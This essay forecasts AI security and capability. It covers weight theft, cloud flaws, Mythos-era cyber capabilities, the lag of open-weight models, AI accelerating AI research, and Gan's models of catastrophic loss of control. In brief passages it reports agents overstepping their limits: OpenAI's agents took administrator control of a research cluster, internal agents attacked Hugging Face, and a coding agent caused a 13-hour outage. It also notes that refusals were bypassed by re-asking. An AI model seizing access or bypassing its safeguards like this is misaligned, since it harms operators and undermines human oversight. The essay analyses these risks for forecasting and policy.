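AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the leading companies at about security level 3 (SL3), which should stop criminals but not states. Anthropic has adopted parts of SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. It also limits outgoing data, though it does so in its network rather than in hardware.

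Even SL3 may be too high a rating. According to the same essay, an unauthorised group used an Anthropic contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company announced the model's restricted release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against insider threats. The essay also warns that a model running inside a company could itself become an insider threat. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster.

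Small risks add up across companies and years. Suppose five developers each face one determined state operation a year, and each operation has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds within five years is about 40%. If each has a 20% chance, it is over 99%. Nobody knows which success rate is closer to the truth, because spies who succeed keep it secret. However, RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

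RAND thought that someone who stole a model's weights would need only two more things, the model's architecture and chips to run it on. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. In 2024 running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A criminal group could therefore use stolen weights on a small scale immediately, while a state with its own data centres could use them on a large scale.

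A spy could also take the know-how and train a new model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limits on outgoing data would not stop those. The thief would still have to pay for the training run, so stolen know-how mostly helps states and rival companies.

### Weak points in the cloud underneath

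Cloud providers store and run model weights on software that thousands of other companies also use, and outsiders can't tell how secure it is. The Atlantic Council found that providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without any action from customers. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would publish the critical ones, but each provider decides what counts as critical.

This omission distorts the public statistics. In March 2026 the main US database listed 339,010 known flaws in software and hardware, and a government catalogue listed the 1,551 that attackers were known to have used, less than half a per cent. The catalogue can include only flaws that have a public identifier, so it omits any that a cloud provider fixed quietly.

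Cloud services developed separately can share a flaw because they use the same open-source components or similar designs. When a researcher finds a flaw in one company's cloud, nobody systematically checks the others for it. The Atlantic Council adds that the shortage of AI chips may push customers to prioritise quick access over security, and that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may have less mature defences. If computing capacity grows 16-fold or more by 2031, much of it may belong to companies with short track records in security.

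### Software flaws after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company gave access to only about 50 organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

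Disclosures then rose steeply. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by 21 large technology companies and software projects in June, and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its advance in exploiting flaws is clearer than its advance in finding them. On an index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, it was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

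Finding flaws helps defenders if they can fix them in time. Defenders have some advantages, since they hold their own source code and, under Project Glasswing, got the model first. However, people have to check each report, write a fix and persuade every user to install it. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that reviewers had examined 1,752 of the findings that the model rated serious. They confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious ones, but thousands of findings were still waiting for review. Anthropic itself says that people can't verify and fix flaws as fast as they are being found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

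An attacker needs only one flaw that can still be exploited in one target, and a published fix can show where to look. RAND describes criminals who between 2015 and 2018 were still using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. Defenders also have less time now. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the average delay between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026.

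So far the public doesn't seem to have suffered more attacks. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls would miss a small increase, or company break-ins that customers never hear about.

The surge in disclosures may also pass if AI tools clear out most of the old flaws in major software, as they apparently had in curl. That software could then be safer by 2031, but old hospital equipment and factory controllers that nobody updates would still be exposed to attackers with much better tools.

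### How far open-weight models trail

Capabilities can spread without theft when developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The average gap is now 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. The two measures can differ because frontier progress comes in jumps, but four months may be a low estimate.

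In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. Open-weight models therefore seem to catch up later on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI used few simulated networks and treats that comparison as weaker evidence.

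Other testers broadly agree that open-weight models trail the best closed models at cyber work. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Aspen Digital reports that a joint test by the British and American institutes placed the newer Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the latest frontier models.

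| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 3 months |
| General capability since January 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cyber, models released January to September 2025, AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, October 2026, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

In these figures, the lag has stayed between three and ten months on several different tests. There is no consistent trend, because the general lag widened slightly while AISI's cyber lag narrowed. Even a steady lag leaves a large difference in what the models can do. If time horizons double every four months, a model six months behind has a horizon about a third as long as the leader's.

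A developer that publishes a model's weights has few safeguards left besides training the model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can often reverse that training. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it refused hacking tasks only occasionally and they could get past a refusal by asking again.

A short lag also makes theft less important for any one capability. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance each year of stealing a given model, and an open-weight model matches it after six months. The theft comes first only about 11% of the time, and the thief then gains at most six months. Theft matters more when nobody plans to publish anything similar, or when a state could do great damage within those months.

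### From a hosted model to a home computer

An open-weight model with a trillion weights still needs the kind of server that few people own. Someone with an ordinary computer has to rent one or wait for a smaller model that performs as well. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to follow one level of general ability, around 145 to 147 points, through these stages.

| Stage | Model and score | Released | Time since o3 |
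|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | OpenAI's o3, 147 | April 2025 | |
| Open weights, needs a server | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 146 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Small enough for one powerful home computer | Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, 145 | February 2026 | 10 months |

Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion weights. Stored as compactly as those of Kimi K2.6, they would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. The score comes from Alibaba's hosted version, and a compressed copy might do slightly worse. The score is also 2.4 points below o3's, a gap of about two months of progress. Roughly this level of ability therefore took about a year to get from OpenAI's servers to a home computer.

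The same intervals give a rough timeline for the spread of Mythos Preview's hacking ability to open-weight models and then to small ones. One estimate assumes that open-weight models trail by the usual six to seven months in cyber. The other adds the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend. Both allow seven more months for a small model to catch up, as in the o3 example.

| Stage | With the usual lag | If the jump has to be made up |
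|---|---|---|
| Restricted hosted release | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Open weights, needs a server | October to November 2026 | May to June 2027 |
| Runs on one powerful home computer | May to June 2027 | December 2027 to January 2028 |

AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The last row is the least certain, because long attacks may need more knowledge and memory than a small model has.

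Publication is the step most likely to take longer, because it depends on a company choosing to give its model away. Alibaba already offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service, and Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights in the United States, did the same with Muse Spark. Chip shortages could slow the Chinese companies that now lead in open weights, although Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Hosts could also make it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. Expensive memory could delay the move to home computers, but people could still run the models on rented servers.

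Falling prices have the opposite effect. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months newer, cost $0.28. Costs fell 2.5-fold in the first pair and 45-fold in the second, a difference probably due more to each company's pricing than to technical progress. Even so, both rates fit Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls at least ninefold a year.

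At that rate, a simulated attack that cost AISI about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost about $1 two years later. If one attempt in eight succeeded against a real target, the cost of a break-in would fall from about $680 to about $8, and attackers could try almost everyone instead of having to choose their victims carefully.

### Counting models above a compute threshold

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models need attention. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models (those widely used, highly cited or otherwise important) would pass a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The median projection was about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, a doubling every year. For 2030, conservative assumptions gave 61 models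 and aggressive assumptions gave 528.

The median is based on the assumption that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Growth of 2.5-fold to 3-fold now looks more likely, so the count may be closer to the conservative figure. The doubling also can't last, because even if every notable model released from 2030 onwards passed the threshold, and the number released each year kept growing by 18%, the total would be under 1,800 by the start of 2036.

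Each of these models is a set of weights that someone has to protect or has already published. But the count is a poor guide to who has a dangerous capability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. According to Epoch AI's estimates, its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is an eleventh of GPT-5's and below even the EU threshold. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but only a large error would change the conclusion. A regulator who watched only models above 10^26 FLOP would miss much of the spread described here.

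### Depending on a few providers

Customers who want the newest capability have few suppliers. Almost all the models that scored above 155 on Epoch AI's index by May 2026 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. A second supplier helps a great deal if the two fail independently. Two such providers that are each down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a component they share, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long.

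If one of four equal providers fails, the other three need a third more capacity to take over its work, and they are unlikely to have that much to spare while chips are scarce.

Past attacks that spread through shared software show how large such losses can be. RAND cites estimates that NotPetya, a destructive program that hit many organisations at once, caused more than $10 billion in losses. WannaCry, which locked people out of their files, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and reportedly hit 40% of health-care organisations. An AI outage would usually do less damage to each customer, since customers' own computers would stay intact, but it could affect all customers at once.

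The cost would grow as agents do more of the work:

**loss = hours of outage × value of work per hour × share that nobody can do another way**

Suppose ten million agents at one provider each do work worth $5 an hour, half of which customers can neither postpone nor do themselves. A 13-hour outage, the length of the one a coding agent caused at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, would cost $325 million. With 16 to 100 times as many agents in 2031, the loss would be $5 billion to $33 billion. If companies had meanwhile lost the staff who could step in, and that share rose from 50% to 90%, the loss would be $9 billion to $59 billion. The starting values are invented, and work may become less valuable per hour as agents multiply, which would lower the result. But the example suggests that greater dependence can nearly double the loss even if outages become no more frequent.

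Governments can also cause outages. eWeek reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 worldwide. That is strong evidence that a government can stop a hosted model, and a good reason for customers in other countries to keep an alternative. An open-weight model on their own machines is the obvious choice, because no provider can change or withdraw it. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, during the July attack when hosted models refused to help.

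### Whether hosting remains a useful control point

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting the best models no longer achieves much, because freely available ones are so close behind. XBOW, a company that tests networks by attacking them, gives this view some support. According to Aspen Digital, XBOW judged that GLM-5.2 would have counted as another Mythos if it had been released six months earlier.

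A six-month head start can still be valuable. Project Glasswing's partners used that kind of lead to find and fix flaws before the public had access to the model, according to Epoch AI. Its value depends on how much defenders can repair in that time, and hospitals can't replace their equipment in six months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week.

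How much control hosting gives providers depends on the type of harm. It gives them little control over harms that need only an older capability and a few runs, such as a break-in at a poorly defended company. If 30% of such attempts use an open-weight model, even perfect filters on hosted models would block at most 70%.

Hosting remains much more useful against harms that need the newest capability or very large numbers of agents. Someone who wants to run a million copies of an open-weight model needs a data centre. The company renting out the chips may not see the requests, but it can ask who is paying and cut off the power. Most accidents also happen where models are used most, so hosting providers can prevent more of them than anyone else as long as customers prefer hosted models for everyday work.

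Forecasters can reasonably assume that by 2031 any capability hosted models have by early 2030 will be available without safeguards, even if the lag between hosted and open-weight models doubles from its recent four to seven months. The main exception would be if the leading publishers of open weights stopped releasing them. That becomes more likely as training gets more expensive, because few companies will give away a model that cost billions of dollars. By 2036 the lag will depend mostly on such business and government decisions, and forecasters can't predict those from the measurements made since 2025.

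## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The forecasts for 2036 and 2046 depend above all on whether AI that does AI research makes progress accelerate. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of growth at recent rates would multiply effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, by 10 billion. Limits on money and electricity will probably keep the number of chips from growing that fast, but algorithms can improve without new power stations. If AI finds better algorithms faster than people did, and each one helps AI find the next, capability could grow faster than every trend measured so far. If that effect fades, progress will slow after 2030 as growth in chips slows.

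### The feedback loop in symbols

One can extend Whitfill and colleagues' formula for algorithmic efficiency, A, by adding research labour, L, to the compute available for experiments, here called C:

**growth rate of A is proportional to C^a × L^b / A^β**

The exponents a and b determine how much progress speeds up when compute and labour, respectively, increase. As before, β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

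When people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does all of it, L depends on how many copies of the AI can run, which doubles if either the chips or the efficiency of the algorithms doubles. Replacing L with A × C gives:

**growth rate of A is proportional to C^(a+b) × A^(b−β)**

If the number of chips is fixed, growth accelerates when b is larger than β, because each improvement adds more research labour than the next one needs. Growth fades if b is smaller.

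The table shows the total improvement in A if β is 1, the number of chips stays fixed, and A takes six months to double the first time.

| Value of b | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95x | 990x | 16,000x |
| 1.0 | 1,000x | 1 million x | 1 trillion x |
| 1.2 | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

With b at 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. A grows a thousandfold in 35 months and another thousandfold in the next nine months, and the formula makes it infinite after 46 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit that the formula leaves out must slow the growth before then. With b at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the first ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, take ten years.

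New chips can sustain a feedback loop that would otherwise fade. With flat spending, better chips alone would increase compute by roughly 30% a year. At that rate, if b is 0.8 and a is 0.2, A eventually grows about 3.7-fold a year, which is close to its starting pace.

The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for scarce compute. Suppose instead that research output is the harmonic mean of compute and labour, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Ten times the labour then raises output only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. A loop that starts above the threshold could therefore drop below it once there are so many AI researchers that they have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

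The 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns extra experimental compute, whereas the threshold depends on extra labour.

### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Project

Early forecasts left out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She based her estimate on biological quantities, ranging from the computation a human brain does while growing up (about 10^24 FLOP) to all the computation done by brains during evolution (about 10^41 FLOP). She then projected when someone could afford such a training run, assuming that AI itself would not affect how chips, spending and algorithms improved. Her median date was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

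Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in 2023. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks in hardware and software research, so further automation comes sooner. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the process by milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The last is AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters call the period between the two the takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. A takeoff of that length would end before 2031 only if the Automated Coder arrived by the middle of 2029. The length of the takeoff therefore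 matters a lot for forecasts of 2031, but hardly at all for forecasts of 2046, which depend on whether the takeoff happens.

Genewein and colleagues take no position on which side of the threshold AI research is on. If each gain in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially, and AI doing research could make it grow faster still. They expect frictions to turn any such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but say nobody knows when those frictions would set in.

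They also calculate that, without any further breakthroughs, better hardware and more efficient algorithms would together cut the compute cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Today's most expensive abilities would therefore become cheap by 2036 even without the loop. The loop would affect how far ahead of those abilities the best models will be, and whether there are years or months to adapt safeguards to each advance.

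### What developers report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models rated it. Forecasts from these two figures differ widely, since a straight line through them reaches 51% by February 2027 and an S-curve reaches 92%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

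Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The gain depends on how much research benefits from extra code. If research output rose with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the research, and if it rose with the fourth root, 1.7 times.

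Staff estimates vary even more. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

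These figures also measure different things. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it at all their work, including meetings. The essay's author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

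### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees.

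METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Without the unreleased models, thezvi concedes, one could read the scores as a single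 jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

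Readers can't check much of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and pointed out that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

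Even if the pace of progress doubled once and then held steady, the forecasts would change. By 2031 Anthropic would have the capability expected for 2036 at the old pace, and by 2036 it would have the capability expected for 2046. If the pace doubled every year instead, the next five years would bring 62 years of progress at the old pace.

A doubling is compatible with either kind of loop, so the assessment doesn't show which is more likely. If AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have been, and did so only by adding labour, one can calculate b from the amount of labour it added. If AI made staff 12 times as productive, b would be about 0.2. If it only doubled the useful labour, b would be about 0.7. The more the staff exaggerate their productivity gains, the stronger the loop must be. Comparing either value of b with the threshold also requires knowing β for the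 same kind of research.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in its current view. Twelve months is also only a fifth of the time to 2031.

Anthropic's own risk reports have been a poor guide to how much AI is speeding up its research. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.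 It also found that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The fastest models in METR's data were not available to customers. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. If the feedback loop between AI and AI research gets stronger, more of a provider's riskiest use will happen inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also running internally.

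### Adding danger to the models

Research-feedback models forecast capability and say nothing about harm. In three papers from November 2026, the economist Li Gan adds a chance of catastrophe, which he defines in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He works with a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet:

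**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)**

**chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)**

State hazard is the risk from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the risk from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises rather than how fast. Slowing capability growth therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, unless researchers use the extra time to learn more about safety. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards for all later models.

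In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an 18-month scenario that starts at the Automated Coder milestone. A developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and AI makes research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff. At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. In the model, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. If that is right, a regulator who reviews a provider once a year could miss most of the danger.

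*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models taking extra compute for safety from either capability research or customers. In this model, if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth, and the developer spends most of that compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The total hazard drops by nearly half in both cases, so the proportional benefit depends less on the starting risk than the percentages do.

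Taking compute from research delays better models, which also hurts customers. Gan finds that this still does less harm than taking compute from customers once research uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

### What a pause does while chips accumulate

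Developers keep acquiring chips during a pause in capability research. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original research path at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety research.

In the approach Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months, then resumes capability research with a smaller share of that compute. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. By Gan's measure, customers lose all of the service's value in the first two years but only 13% over five years, because the service improves later.

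The plan's benefit depends on how fast the developer's compute grows. Repeating the path a year late takes an eighth of its compute in Gan's model. It would take a fifth if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and 38% if compute grew by 30%, which would leave much less for safety. The benefit also depends on how productive safety research is. To keep the monthly hazard below about 1% without more than a year's delay, any policy would need safety research to be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and a developer can't know in advance whether it will be.

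In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country that has stopped at a fixed capability and a follower six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of accumulating chips, it would need 5.7 months, which leaves inspectors less time to notice and respond. Under Gan's assumptions about costs and payoffs, both countries would find the agreement worth keeping for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much.

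The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan in which the United States and China would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, a period that includes the ten-year forecast date. Five years is far longer than either limit. But the slowdown in chip growth that makes a pause less productive would also make the agreement last longer, because a cheater would gain less by waiting.

### Which numbers are measured

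| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 2.5x a year for chips sold; Gan assumes 4x for a developer | Measured for recent years, assumed for later ones |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x to 6x a year | Estimated from past models |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | About 2x | Measured at one company, with most of the evidence withheld |
| AI's share of that acceleration | About 80% | METR's tentative judgement |
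| Whether b is larger than β | Unknown | Not measured |
| Speed-up of research during the takeoff | 10x | Assumed by Gan |
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Effect of a year of safety research at a 5% share | Cuts the hazard by 64% | Fitted by Gan to another of the group's judgements |

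The entries become less certain down the table, and the last two largely determine Gan's results. Gan acknowledges this and calls his numbers a scenario. His models are useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, but not for estimating the probability of catastrophe for 2031. They also leave out ordinary misuse and outages. Forecasting those would require separate estimates of how each changes during a takeoff.

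In their RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners should reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research. They also want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential takeoff models and compare the models' predictions with events.

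Repeating METR's assessment each year would provide such a comparison. If the loop is fading, Anthropic's pace should level off even as Claude takes over more of the research. If the loop is above the threshold, the pace should keep rising even without faster growth in chips. A few more assessments could rule out the extreme cases before 2031 if developers let outsiders see and publish the data.

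## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and scenarios, and their record

The most important numbers in the takeoff models come from people's judgement, which is also the only kind of evidence that covers the whole expected-events formula at once. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys, panels and tournaments, and governments use expert opinion to write scenarios. Most of these forecasts can't be checked for years. Of those that can be checked now, some were much too cautious and others much too bold.

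### How researchers collect forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the latest round, published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers date from December 2024, before the release of any model with a 50% time horizon of an hour or more.

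A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its experts include computer scientists, industry staff, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

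In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that all but three of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years and only nine worked at a leading AI company. People who choose to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than most, though they also know more about it.

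A tournament adds a score. The usual one is the Brier score:

**score = (forecast − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Organisers average the score over many questions, because one surprise is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. They can't score a forecast about 2046 until that year.

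### How wording moves the answer by decades

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

In the latest survey, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 56 years apart. The dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation.

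| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2016 | 2061 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, late 2024 | 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
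| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, late 2024 | 2098 |
| Most LEAP panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| An AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2030 |

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Perhaps people who think of a whole occupation, such as nursing, remember difficulties that don't occur to them when they think of separate tasks. Someone making a forecast for 2046 could cite the same survey to assume either that human-level AI will probably exist by then or that it will still be half a century away.

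Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, people tend to give later forecasts when asked for the chance by a given year than when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%.

The forecast date by which AI could do every task has also moved earlier with each survey. It was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in late 2024. The respondents weren't the same people each time, but the fact that the date moved earlier every time suggests that researchers react to progress more than they anticipate it.

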